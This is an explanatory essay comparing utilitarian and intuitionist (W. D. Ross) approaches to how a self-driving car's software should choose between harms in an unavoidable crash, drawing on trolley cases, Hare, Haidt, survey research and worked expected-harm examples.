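# Utilitarian and intuitionist approaches to split-second moral decisions by machines

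## The split-second choice and the two schools

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake without a human driver. Occasionally, such a car will be unable to avoid a collision, but how it manoeuvres may still affect who is harmed. Two schools of moral philosophy differ on what it should do then. Utilitarians hold that the right act or rule is the one with the best total consequences for everyone affected, with each person counting equally. Intuitionists hold that there are several basic moral duties, including a strong duty not to injure innocent people, and that no single calculation can replace them. This disagreement began before cars existed, but it now matters in practice because someone has to decide in advance what the software will do.

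### Five people, twelve metres ahead

Suppose a self-driving car with one passenger is travelling along a city street at 50 km/h, which is 13.89 metres per second. Five people are suddenly in its lane, 12 metres ahead. The sensors and computer take 0.2 seconds to detect them and apply the brakes, and in that time the car covers 2.78 metres. It has 9.22 metres left. Hard braking on a dry road slows it by about 8 metres per second every second, and the usual formula for constant deceleration gives the speed at the end of that distance:

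v² = 13.89² − (2 × 8 × 9.22) ≈ 45.4, so v ≈ 6.7 m/s, or about 24 km/h.

The car needs just under 15 metres to stop and has 12, so it reaches the five at that speed roughly 1.1 seconds after they appear. A human driver who takes a full second to react would travel 13.9 metres before braking, and so would hit them at 50 km/h.

The delays and the braking rate are assumed round numbers, and the result is sensitive to them. If the car took half a second to respond instead of a fifth, it would hit the five at about 38 km/h.

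A real crash shows the same mechanism at lower speeds. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a driverless Waymo robotaxi with nobody on board struck a 9-year-old who was crossing midblock in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The child had minor injuries. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports Waymo's figures. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 km/h to under 10) before contact, while in the company's computer model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The figure for the human driver deserves some caution because it comes from Waymo's own model and the company published it in its own defence.

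The choice becomes morally difficult when protecting one person endangers another, which braking for one child does not do. Suppose that if the car brakes in its lane, each of five pedestrians ahead has a 5% risk of death. If it swerves onto the pavement, it misses all five, but a bystander there has a 20% risk of death. In a variant of the case, the car can also swerve into a barrier, which spares everyone on foot but gives the passenger a 10% risk of death.

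These percentages are invented for the example. The 5% is at least believable. *Effect of reducing the posted speed limit to 30 km per hour*, a study of pedestrian collisions in Toronto, cites a meta-analysis that puts a pedestrian's risk of death at 5% for an impact at about 30 km/h, though the same page also gives a 90% chance of survival at that speed, which implies a 10% risk. The 20% has no similar source. A more dangerous impact on the pavement is plausible, because a car that is turning hard cannot brake as hard, but nobody measured that risk.

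The bystander is innocent in the relevant sense, having neither created the danger nor agreed to be exposed to it. Whether the five are innocent depends on how they came to be in the road, which the case does not specify. The passenger did nothing to put the five there but did choose to get into the car.

### Design time and run time

All of this happens in about a second, which is too little time for anyone to think about ethics. The car's software does not need to. At run time, the moment in which the software acts, its motion planner repeatedly generates possible paths, scores them and selects one. The scoring method was in place long before the five people appeared, because people decide how the software will behave during the months of design time.

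Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, explain why the distinction matters for blame. When a human driver makes a bad choice in an emergency, other people usually don't condemn it, because the driver had only a fraction of a second and incomplete information. That excuse is much weaker for a manufacturer, because although the computer acts within milliseconds, research, public debate and legislation can all inform the policy it carries out. A manufacturer cannot avoid the question by keeping the software simple either. As Sütfeld and colleagues point out, even a bare rule such as "always stay in the lane" fixes an answer. In the 50 km/h case it puts the five in danger, and the engineers who wrote the rule chose that outcome whether or not they pictured it.

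Scale also matters, because a driver's swerve is one act by one person, whereas the same algorithm may run in millions of cars. If a single car would face such a choice once in ten thousand years of use, a fleet of a million would face one about a hundred times a year. The designers are therefore choosing a policy for a class of emergencies, most of which they will never hear about in detail.

Engineers can debate for a year how much weight a bystander on the pavement should have, but they can't settle every question in advance. The risks in the example are exact only because someone made them up, whereas in a real emergency the software must estimate whether there is a bystander and how great the risk to that person would be.

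### The utilitarian and the intuitionist

Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed classical utilitarianism in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Utilitarians judge an act, or in some versions a general rule, by its effect on everyone's wellbeing. No one's life counts for more because they are the customer, a friend, or standing where cars do not normally go. Since the results of a swerve are uncertain, a utilitarian works with expected harm, which is the probability of injury multiplied by its severity, added up over everyone at risk. The fact that the car would have to turn towards the bystander to spare the five matters only through its consequences, for instance if pedestrians stopped trusting pavements.

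Intuitionism is mostly associated with W. D. Ross, the Oxford philosopher who published *The Right and the Good* in 1930. Ross thought that people have separate duties, such as keeping promises, making good the wrongs they have done, helping others and not injuring them. He called these prima facie duties, meaning that each holds unless a weightier duty in the same situation overrides it. For the people who decide the car's policy, a duty to protect the five may conflict with a duty not to injure the bystander, and an intuitionist expects the second duty to be stronger, other things being equal. But no formula ranks the two in every case, so someone has to look at the particulars and judge.

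Intuitionists say we know the basic duties exist because they are self-evident. The lecture notes *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases* reproduce a strict definition of this term by the contemporary intuitionist Robert Audi. A proposition is self-evident if adequately understanding it justifies a person in believing it, and if believing it on the basis of that understanding amounts to knowing it. The definition does not require the understanding to come quickly.

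### Two meanings of "intuitionist"

Psychologists use "intuitionist" for a claim about the speed of moral judgement. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) proposed the social intuitionist model, which challenged the view, then dominant in psychology, that people reach moral verdicts by reasoning. Jonathan Haidt argued that people usually begin with a moral intuition, a judgement of good or bad that appears suddenly in consciousness without any awareness of having weighed evidence. Reasoning comes afterwards, if at all, when the person has to justify the verdict to somebody else. Haidt compared the reasoner to a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth.

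Haidt's model has four core processes. An intuition produces a judgement, and the person then searches for reasons to support it. Those reasons, passed on in conversation, may trigger new intuitions in a listener. People can also change their views simply because their friends have taken a view, without hearing any reasons. Haidt allowed two further processes, which he thought were rare. People sometimes reason their way to a conclusion against their first reaction, chiefly when that reaction is weak. They also sometimes change their minds by imagining themselves in another person's place, which triggers a competing intuition.

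Some of Haidt's evidence came from stories about offensive acts that hurt no one, such as eating one's own dead pet dog. In a 1993 study he ran with two colleagues, most American and Brazilian participants agreed that nobody was harmed in these stories but usually called the acts wrong. How much an act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their beliefs about harm did. Haidt also cited laboratory work in which people began automatically evaluating words and faces within a quarter of a second. That is well under the 1.1 seconds of the example, although reacting to a word on a screen is very different from choosing whom a car should hit.

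Haidt offered the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact. He stressed that it describes how people make moral judgements rather than how they ought to make them, and he cited evidence that people who follow their moral intuitions in public policy often bring about poor or disastrous results.

The two kinds of intuitionism are therefore independent. A utilitarian can accept all of Haidt's psychology and conclude that snap judgements are a bad guide for software, and a follower of Ross can have an immediate reaction to a case and reject it after thinking it over. Haidt made the two slightly easier to confuse by describing the philosophical theory as one on which people grasp moral truths by something like perception, without reflection. That description fits some intuitionists, but it does not fit the idea that self-evidence depends on adequate understanding, which may take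 a lot of thought. The terms are easiest to keep apart if "intuitionism" names the philosophical theory and "moral intuition" names the quick judgement that psychologists study.

### Switch and Footbridge

Philosophers and psychologists have mostly used runaway trams to argue about choices like the car's. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, started with a pilot whose aeroplane is about to crash and who must decide whether to steer from a more to a less inhabited area. She then gave a more constrained example, in which a tram is out of control and its driver can do nothing except choose between two tracks. There are five workmen on the first and a single workman on the second, and the tram will kill whoever is in its way. She thought people would say without hesitation that the driver should take the track with one man, but that the same people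 would be appalled by a judge who had an innocent man executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages. Both cases weigh one life against five, so something other than the number of deaths must explain the difference.

Foot based her explanation on two duties, a negative duty not to injure people and a positive duty to aid them. The judge would injure one person to aid others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter. The tram driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so he "should do the least injury he can".

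Judith Jarvis Thomson, the American philosopher who named the trolley problem, changed who makes the choice. In a 1976 paper, she imagined that the driver has died of shock and a passenger must decide whether to turn the trolley. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) gave the decision to a bystander next to the switch. The change matters because a driver who fails to turn kills five people, whereas a bystander who does nothing only fails to save them. If the bystander may still throw the switch, then killing one person is not always worse than letting five die. Thomson believed at the time that the bystander may, but she later changed her mind, as Lillehammer records in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*.

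Her 1976 paper also contained the other famous case, in which the only way to stop a trolley heading for five people is to make a very large man fall from a bridge onto the track in front of it, killing him but saving the five. Short versions of the two cases are now standard under the names Switch and Footbridge, and Greene presents them together in *Moral Dilemmas and the "Trolley Problem"*. Most people approve of diverting the trolley, but only a minority would push the man.

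Cases in which harming one person would save several others are called sacrificial dilemmas. Experimenters label the answers with terms from moral theory. Accepting the sacrifice is the "utilitarian response", and refusing it is the "deontological response", after deontology, the family of theories, including Ross's intuitionism, built on duties and rights. The labels are part of the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process model, the hypothesis that fast automatic processing favours deontological responses and slow deliberation favours utilitarian ones.

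The labels are poor descriptions of what people believe. The psychologists Guy Kahane and Jim Everett object, in a chapter that Lillehammer summarises, that some answers classed as utilitarian are only tenuously related to what philosophers mean by the word. They also argue that even a genuinely utilitarian tendency in someone's trolley answers does not extend to the rest of that person's moral thinking. Foot, for example, would have the tram driver steer towards the one man, so an experimenter would score her answer as utilitarian, but her reason was a ranking of duties that utilitarians reject.

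People's answers also depend on how the case is presented. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews a small experiment with 40 participants in which 70% pushed the man off the bridge in a virtual-reality simulation, while only 20% gave the utilitarian response to a questionnaire. It is unlikely that half the sample changed moral theory between the two.

### From trams to cars

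Foot had begun with a pilot and a driver, so the step from trolleys to cars was short. By October 2015, when a Tesla software update brought autopilot to privately owned cars, engineers and philosophers were already asking how an automated vehicle should crash. Experimenters adapted their methods to this question. In one study that Sütfeld and colleagues describe, participants sat in the cockpit of a virtual trolley rather than beside the track. A stationary trolley blocked the middle of three lines, so they had to steer left or right within 2.5 seconds. Sütfeld and colleagues then put people in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road, with a different obstacle in each of two lanes.

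Parts of the trolley literature apply fairly directly to the 50 km/h case. The car is in the position of Foot's driver rather than Thomson's bystander, because the car itself will strike the five if it stays in lane. Swerving onto the pavement is closer to Switch than to Footbridge. Thomson considered testing whether an agent uses a victim to save others by asking if the rescue would still have worked had the victim vanished just beforehand. In Footbridge it would have failed, because the man's body stops the trolley. The swerve would still save the five without the pedestrian, and would go better with no one in the way. The test therefore distinguishes the swerve from Footbridge, though Thomson thought it too simple to settle what is permissible.

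Other features do not carry over. In the classic dilemmas every outcome is certain, but here each person has only some chance of dying. In another chapter that Lillehammer summarises, the philosophers Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless discuss the objection that trolley cases ignore risk. They argue that imposing a risk on someone is itself a kind of harm, and that innocent people have a right against it, though other considerations can override that right. If they are correct, the bystander on the pavement has a complaint even in the four cases out of five in which he survives. In the same volume Sven Nyholm, who works on the ethics of automated vehicles, defends the comparison with trolleys partly because working out how a car crash differs from a trolley case helps to show what matters in the crash. Whether real roads ever present such a clean choice is a separate question for both engineers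 and philosophers.

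## The utilitarian case: choose the least expected harm

Utilitarianism began largely as a theory for lawmakers, and a policy for a fleet of cars is more like a law than one driver's choice. Bentham opened *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) with pleasure and pain, which he believed govern what people do. Epicurus and Francis Hutcheson had already made both central to morality, but Martin (2020) notes in *The Construction of Utilitarian Moral Behaviour* that Bentham was the first to use the principle in legislation.

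Utilitarians give everyone's wellbeing equal consideration. Mill credited Bentham with the maxim "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one", and Sidgwick wrote that from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is no more important than another's. The contemporary utilitarian Peter Singer applies the same principle to interests, so a given amount of suffering matters equally, whoever suffers it. Utilitarians also aggregate, adding up the harms to different people, so several small risks can outweigh a single larger one.

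Utilitarians hold people responsible for what they allow as well as for what they do. In *On Liberty*, Mill wrote that a person can harm others by inaction and is accountable for it, although he thought society should be much slower to punish inaction. Singer's best-known example, from 1972, is a passer-by who could pull a drowning child out of a shallow pond but would get muddy clothes. Someone who walks on has done something very wrong without touching the child. Foot's distinction between injuring people and failing to aid them therefore does not matter in itself to a utilitarian, and a car needs the same justification for staying in its lane as for leaving it.

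### Working out the case

A utilitarian has to give each manoeuvre a number. If a manoeuvre puts n people at risk, its expected harm is

H = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

where p₁ is the probability that the manoeuvre injures the first person, s₁ is the severity of that injury, and so on for the others. The software works out H for every available path and takes the path with the lowest total. If a death counts as 1 and, for simplicity, lesser injuries count as 0, then H is the expected number of deaths. The car travelling at 50 km/h has these options:

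| Manoeuvre | Who is at risk | Expected deaths | Deaths in 100 such emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Five pedestrians, 5% each | 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 | 25 |
| Swerve onto the pavement | One bystander, 20% | 1 × 0.20 = 0.20 | 20 |
| Swerve into the barrier | One passenger, 10% | 1 × 0.10 = 0.10 | 10 |

If there is a barrier, a utilitarian chooses it and the passenger bears the danger. Without one, the utilitarian chooses the pavement, because 0.20 is less than 0.25.

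Linking the pedestrians' risks would not change these totals. If the five risks are independent, there is about a 23% chance that braking kills at least one person. If the five would either all live or all die, there is a 5% chance that it kills all five. The expected number of deaths is 0.25 in both cases, so a designer who particularly wants to avoid a crash with five deaths would have to add something to the formula.

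If the bystander's risk is 30% instead of 20%, steering onto the pavement has an expected harm of 0.30 deaths, and the car should brake and put the five in danger. The tipping point is 25%, and an older bystander or a slightly faster impact might be enough to cross it. The risk to the five is just as uncertain. At 10% each, the higher of the Toronto study's two figures, braking has an expected harm of 0.50 deaths, and the pavement is the better choice even if the bystander's risk is 30%.

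So the verdict depends on estimates that the car makes in milliseconds. A utilitarian can reply that a mistake does little harm when the true risks of braking and swerving are close. If the software puts the bystander's risk at 20% when it is really 30%, swerving causes 0.05 more expected deaths than braking. Mistakes do more harm when the software has misread the scene. If it has detected one person on the pavement and there are three, swerving causes 0.60 expected deaths, 0.35 more than braking.

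Severity is also harder to quantify than it looks in the table. Most people a car hits at 24 km/h survive, some with permanent injuries, so a realistic formula needs a value for how many broken legs or brain injuries count as much as one death. Someone has to choose these values at design time, because no sensor can measure them.

### Acts, rules and Hare's two levels

Utilitarians disagree about what to evaluate. Act utilitarians judge each act by its own consequences. Rule utilitarians judge an act by whether it follows the rules that would have the best results if everyone adopted them. In the case without a barrier, an act utilitarian who trusts the estimates wants the car to swerve, because this avoids 0.05 expected deaths. A rule utilitarian might want a rule that cars never mount the pavement. Suppose that in one emergency in ten, the software has missed three more people there, each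 with a 20% risk of death. Swerving then adds 0.60 expected deaths in that emergency, an average of 0.06 across all ten, which is more than the 0.05 avoided.

The difference between act and rule utilitarianism is smaller than it looks. An act utilitarian who knew about the missed pedestrians would add 0.06 to the score of every pavement swerve and reach the same verdict without a rule. If rules can be arbitrarily detailed, the best rule for each situation prescribes the best act.

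The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought each kind of utilitarianism had a proper role. In his lecture *Moral Conflicts* (1978), he distinguished two levels of moral thinking, an idea he developed fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles that their upbringing has trained into them, such as keeping promises and not killing the innocent. These are close to the duties on Ross's list, and Hare also called them prima facie principles. At the critical level, people work out which principles to teach and what to do when two of them conflict.

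Hare described two imaginary characters to show how the levels relate. The "archangel" has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses, so he can examine every feature of a new situation at once and doesn't need trained principles. The "prole", a name Hare took from Orwell, cannot think critically at all and has to get his principles from other people. Everyone is a bit of both. How far people should trust themselves to think like the archangel depends on their abilities at the time, and Hare did not regard it as a philosophical question.

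Hare argued that the logic of moral words makes critical thinking utilitarian. Anyone who judges that the car ought to swerve must make the same judgement about every exactly similar case, including imaginary ones in which they are the bystander, the passenger or one of the five. Hare concluded that the only judgement a person could accept from all of those positions is the one that does best overall for everyone involved. Many philosophers reject this step, since someone might accept the same rule in every position and still care how it divides the harm.

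Hare gave practical reasons for having simple principles. People cannot learn principles beyond a certain complexity, and a principle has to be general to help in situations that are never quite alike. Intuitive thinking is also needed in moments of stress, when "there is no time for critical thinking". Hare's example of acting without trained reactions was a driver who has to decide afresh at every moment what to do with the steering wheel and brake. People also cheat when they weigh consequences, because someone in trouble easily persuades himself that a lie will do a lot of good and little harm. A firm disposition against lying protects him from that mistake.

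To choose principles, critical thinkers look at how common different situations are. Hare compared this to seat belts. In some crashes, a belt makes things worse, for instance if the car catches fire and an unbelted driver would have been thrown clear. But if belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, someone who wants to avoid injury should always wear one. He thought critics of utilitarianism wrongly argued from the 5%. The usual counterexample is close to Foot's judge: a sheriff hangs an innocent man, certain that nobody will ever find out. Hare agreed that decent people are appalled by this, and he thought they should be, because an upbringing that makes people condemn killing the innocent has very good consequences in the world as it is. He concluded that their revulsion is no evidence against utilitarianism, although in some bizarre case the killing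 might still be right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains the same reasoning with two measures. A principle's observance utility is the good that comes from people following it, and its acceptance utility is roughly the good that comes from their trying to follow it. A principle that allowed adultery when a marriage was already breaking up might do better than a flat ban if people applied it correctly, but it might do worse in practice because people tempted by adultery easily convince themselves that a marriage is finished.

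The philosophers Bernard Williams and J. L. Mackie both doubted that one person could think at both levels. Someone who believes that a ban on killing the innocent exists only to produce good results will find it hard to treat the ban as binding when breaking it seems to produce better ones. Hare answered that a military commander can keep tactics, the overall aim and the general principles of war in mind together. This comparison supports him less than he needed, because a commander drops a principle of war as soon as it stops helping, and Hare wanted moral principles to be firmer.

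### Fast computation and poor information

The objection has less force against a car, because engineers can do the critical thinking at design time and give the software simple rules to follow at run time. The software has no access to the engineers' reasons, so it cannot use them to make an exception. But the engineers still face the temptation Hare worried about. A manufacturer sells cars to the people who ride in them, so its engineers have a motive to conclude that protecting passengers is best for everyone.

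The software may not need simple rules at all. *Moral Thinking*, a review of Hare's book in the London Review of Books, says that people rely on such rules in daily life because they often have little time to think and do not know all the facts. A computer can compare many paths in the time a driver takes to notice the danger, and it has no wish to save itself. The workshop paper *Decision Procedures for Artificial Moral Agents* argues that how an agent should make ethical decisions depends on its capacities, so some machines should use different procedures from people. On that view, a fast enough machine might calculate expected harm directly.

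The car is fast like the archangel but lacks its complete knowledge. It has to infer from camera, radar or laser signals whether a shape on the pavement is a person, how the person will move, and how badly an impact would injure them.

The formula already uses probabilities, so uncertainty alone does not justify a simple rule. If the bystander's risk is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the software can use 20% and compare as before. The problem comes from choosing the lowest of many uncertain scores. Suppose braking has a true expected harm of 0.25, which the motion planner estimates exactly. The planner also scores ten different swerves, each with a true expected harm of 0.26, but each estimate is independently 0.05 too high or too low, with equal probability. Each swerve therefore scores 0.31 or 0.21. The chance that at least one scores 0.21 is 1 − (½)¹⁰, or more than 99.9%, so the car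 almost always swerves when it should have braked. Decision analysts call this effect the optimiser's curse. Faster computation can make it worse, because a planner that scores more paths has more chances to find one that looks safer than it is.

It would help if engineers required the car to stay in its lane unless another path scores better by at least 0.10. With the ten swerves, the apparent gain is only 0.04, so the car brakes. But the car also brakes in the original case without a barrier and gives up a real gain of 0.05. Engineers who knew how large the errors typically were could correct the scores instead, but they would need good data on rare emergencies.

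Hare's argument for simple rules therefore still applies to machines, but mainly because of ignorance, since self-interest and lack of time matter much less. How simple a utilitarian should make the car's rules then depends largely on how accurate the car's estimates are, which engineers can partly measure.

### Separate persons and shared risks

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, complained in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians do not take the distinction between persons seriously. Accepting pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later makes sense because the same person gets the benefit. When a car reduces the total expected harm by endangering a bystander to protect five others, the bystander bears most of the remaining harm and gets nothing in return.

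One reply is that everyone does get something in return if we judge the policy before an emergency happens. This argument was first made about whether to allow self-driving cars at all. The philosopher Patrick Lin had pointed out that if such cars cut annual US road deaths from 32,000 to 16,000, they might do so by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, answered that whether a decision is in someone's interest depends on the risks at the time of the decision. A traveller who takes a plane because it is safer than a boat has chosen sensibly even if the plane crashes. A glued-in windscreen may occasionally delay a rescue until the victim bleeds to death, but having one was still in that person's interest. If self-driving cars lower everyone's risk, then allowing them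 does not sacrifice some people for others.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject the utilitarian idea that maximising the good is the only moral principle, and they believe a state may not violate one person's basic rights to benefit others, however large the benefit. Their argument is useful to utilitarians because it does not assume utilitarianism and appeals only to each person's own interests. It applies only if no identifiable group's risks increase.

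A utilitarian can extend the argument to the crash itself. Seven people are involved: the five, the bystander and the passenger. Someone equally likely to be any of them has a 3.6% risk of death if the car brakes, 2.9% if it swerves onto the pavement and 1.4% if it hits the barrier. Anyone in that position who wanted to stay alive would choose the barrier, or the pavement if there were no barrier.

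But people are not equally likely to be in every position. Compared with braking, the pavement policy benefits a person only if, in emergencies like this one, they are in the road more than four times as often as they are the bystander, because the bystander's risk is four times as high. In this example people are in the road five times as often on average, so the average person gains. Someone who walks everywhere but rarely crosses a busy road may well lose. The barrier policy is worse for people who often ride in self-driving cars and seldom walk. Both groups are identifiable, so the condition fails, at least for this kind of emergency taken alone.

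The utilitarian can widen the comparison again to include human driving. Someone who mostly walks on pavements may lose slightly from the crash policy but gain much more from having careful computers replace tired or drunk drivers. That is probably true, but it shows only that the walker is better off with these cars than with human drivers. The same cars might be better still for the walker with a different crash policy, such as keeping the largest risk to any one person as low as possible, which in this case means braking. To justify the policy that is worse for the walker, the utilitarian must return to the original argument that total expected harm is lower.

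### The motorcyclist's helmet

Suppose a car cannot avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, and only one of them is wearing a helmet. The helmet lowers the rider's risk of death from 30% to 20%, to use invented figures. Software that minimises expected harm will steer towards the rider with the helmet, who is hit because of taking a precaution, while the careless rider is spared.

*Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (Hevelke 2016) considers cars that weigh potential victims against each other to minimise the number and severity of injuries. It treats bad incentives as one of the main problems, along with raised risks for particular groups, fairness and the danger of using victims as mere means. Within these emergencies, the incentive to ride without a helmet can be strong. Suppose half of all riders wear helmets and the car meets pairs of riders at random. It always hits a helmeted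 rider over a bareheaded one, and picks at random if both riders are the same. A helmeted rider is then hit 75% of the time and a bareheaded rider 25% of the time. If a collision kills 20% of helmeted riders and 30% of bareheaded ones, the risk of death is 15% with a helmet and 7.5% without. If the car always chose at random, the figures would be 10% and 15%.

Utilitarians can object to the policy on their own terms. When half of riders wear helmets, targeting the helmeted rider causes 0.225 deaths per emergency, compared with 0.25 for a random choice. If riders responded by giving up helmets and fewer than about 29% still wore them, the policy would cause more deaths than random choice did at the original rate of helmet use. It would do net harm well before helmet use fell that far, because helmets also protect riders in ordinary crashes that involve no choice between victims. A rule utilitarian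 therefore has a reason to make the software ignore protective equipment.

This reply depends on riders changing their behaviour, and most of them probably would not. Cars would very rarely have to choose between two motorcyclists, while ordinary crashes are common, so wearing a helmet would still be a good idea even for a rider who knew about the policy. If so, the incentive is too weak to do much harm, and the utilitarian must again choose to hit the careful rider. A utilitarian could still object that the policy would damage public trust if people learned that cars aim at riders with helmets. But the critic's objection is that the policy would be unfair to the careful rider even if nobody found out about it or changed their habits.

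Passengers also have protection that other people lack. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) did the best-known research on whom people want a self-driving car to protect, in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. In the 2016 *Science* version, they asked whether a car may avoid a motorcycle by swerving into a wall, given that its passenger is more likely to survive than the rider. As in the helmet case, the danger goes to whoever can best withstand it, but the unfairness is less obvious because the passenger's car created the danger to the rider.

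### Approving of the car and buying it

Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints that version with notes for students. It reports six online surveys of 1,928 US residents, conducted between June and November 2015. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and received 25 cents each.

In the first survey, 182 people considered a car that could kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians, and 76% of them judged it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. Their median answer to how such cars should be programmed was 85, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). The second survey, with 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from one to a hundred. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved. A strict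 utilitarian would be indifferent when one person dies either way, so most participants apparently gave some extra weight to the passenger, or to staying on course.

People approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers but were less willing to buy one. In the third survey, 259 people imagined themselves in the car, in some versions with a family member. On average, they still rated the sacrifice as moral, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and a relative was 19 on a scale of 1 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among different algorithms. An algorithm that would kill the car's passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

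The last two surveys were about regulation. In the fifth, 376 people were more willing to have the law enforce self-sacrifice by an algorithm than by a human driver, but average support was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth, 393 people gave a median likelihood of 59 for buying an unregulated car and 21 for buying one that the government required to minimise casualties.

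Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. People would like everyone else to have the car that minimises casualties while they ride in one that protects them. A government could require casualty-minimising cars, but buyers might then keep human-driven cars for longer, and the delay could cause more deaths than the rule prevented.

People often decline to buy what they admit would be best for everyone, so the survey results don't show that the utilitarian policy is morally wrong. They do affect which rule a utilitarian should recommend. If self-driving cars would save 16,000 lives a year, as in Lin's hypothetical, delaying them by a year would mean 16,000 more deaths. Choosing the barrier over braking saves 0.15 lives each time, so it would take more than 100,000 such emergencies to offset those deaths. If the surveys predict real purchases, a rule utilitarian has a strong reason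 to let cars protect their passengers.

There are good reasons to doubt the finding that people judge utilitarian cars to be moral but do not want to buy them. The participants were not a representative sample, and they were answering questions about a product almost nobody had used. The researchers warned that the gap reflected opinion at the start of a new public issue and might not last. Later work suggests that it also depends on the questions. Martin objected that the original scenarios described the crash from the passenger's point of view and never from the pedestrians'. In nine experiments for a doctoral thesis, Martin tested the effect of presenting both perspectives, and found that participants who were given both did want to buy and ride in the utilitarian car they judged to be moral.

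The original scenarios also made every death certain. A representative German survey, whose corresponding author was Krügel of the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt, asked instead about driving manoeuvres that carry risks. Its participants were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users, which suggests that the social dilemma may be milder when the danger is uncertain. Neither study repeats the 2015 surveys exactly, so neither refutes their results. But the passenger in the barrier case has a 90% chance of surviving, and someone who would never buy a car that was certain to kill them might still accept those odds.

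## The intuitionist case: several duties and no single sum

Intuitionists agree with utilitarians that it matters how much harm a car does. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, accepted that people with no special obligations ought to do whatever produces the most good, but he thought people usually do have such obligations. His main opponents were G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, who defended "ideal utilitarianism", the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most good, counting things like knowledge as well as pleasure. Ross complained that on this theory a neighbour matters only as someone who might benefit. A neighbour may also be a friend, a creditor or someone relying on a promise, and Ross thought each of these relations creates a separate duty.

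### Ross's list

Ross gave the following list of duties. The last column applies them to the car travelling at 50 km/h.

| Prima facie duty | What it rests on | Possible bearing on the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | A promise, stated or implied | Any assurance of safety the manufacturer gave the passenger |
| Reparation | A wrong the agent has already done | Amends to the victims, if a known fault made the crash worse |
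| Gratitude | Services the agent has received | None |
| Justice | A distribution of happiness that does not match merit | Perhaps a reason not to make careful people suffer for careless ones |
| Beneficence | The chance to improve other people's lives | Sparing the five |
| Self-improvement | The chance to improve one's own character or understanding | None |
| Non-maleficence | The chance of harming others | Not injuring the bystander, the passenger or the five |

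Ross did not claim that the list was complete. Later in the chapter he treated justice and self-improvement as ways of producing good, which brings them under beneficence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) therefore credits him with five basic duties.

W. D. Ross compared prima facie duties to physical forces. Gravity pulls a body in one direction, but how the body moves depends on all the forces acting on it. Similarly, an act can tend to be wrong because it injures one person and tend to be right because it helps another. Whether it is actually right depends on everything about it.

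A duty outweighed in such a conflict still has moral force. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise in order to relieve another person's distress should feel some compunction and try to make it up to the person they let down. So even if the car was right to swerve, its manufacturer would still owe the injured bystander at least compensation.

### Why harming is worse than failing to help

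Ross thought non-maleficence was separate from beneficence and stricter, even though someone who injures another person also fails to do that person good. He pointed out that people do not generally think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive, or to steal from one person to give alms to another. In his later book *Foundations of Ethics*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said that the duty to harm no one is more pressing than the duty to do good to everyone "except when the evil is very substantially outweighed by the good".

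That exception makes Ross's position moderate. He thought nearly every act, even a right one, has some bad effect on innocent people, so a ban on all such effects would rule out almost everything. But a small net benefit does not justify an injury. In the case without a barrier, swerving reduces expected deaths from 0.25 to 0.20, which is hardly a substantial gain. An intuitionist who regards the swerve as injuring the bystander to help the five would therefore have the car brake.

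Ross's best-known argument against deciding by small gains is about promises. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. If only the total matters, the promise should be broken. Ross thought it would take a much larger difference to justify that. Utilitarians reply that broken promises damage trust, so the totals were wrong. Ross answered that we can include the damage to trust and still imagine a case in which breaking the promise comes out slightly ahead. He also imagined two men dying together alone, one of whom has made the other a promise. Ross thought the promise would still be binding, even though keeping it could not affect public trust.

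The same reasoning applies to swerving onto the pavement. Suppose a utilitarian counts the fear of walking on pavements that this would cause as equal to 0.08 deaths. The swerve then scores 0.28, against 0.25 for braking, so the car should brake. But if the bystander's risk is 16% instead of 20%, the swerve scores 0.24 and the car should swerve. A follower of Ross will doubt that a difference of 0.01 could make it right to drive at someone on a pavement.

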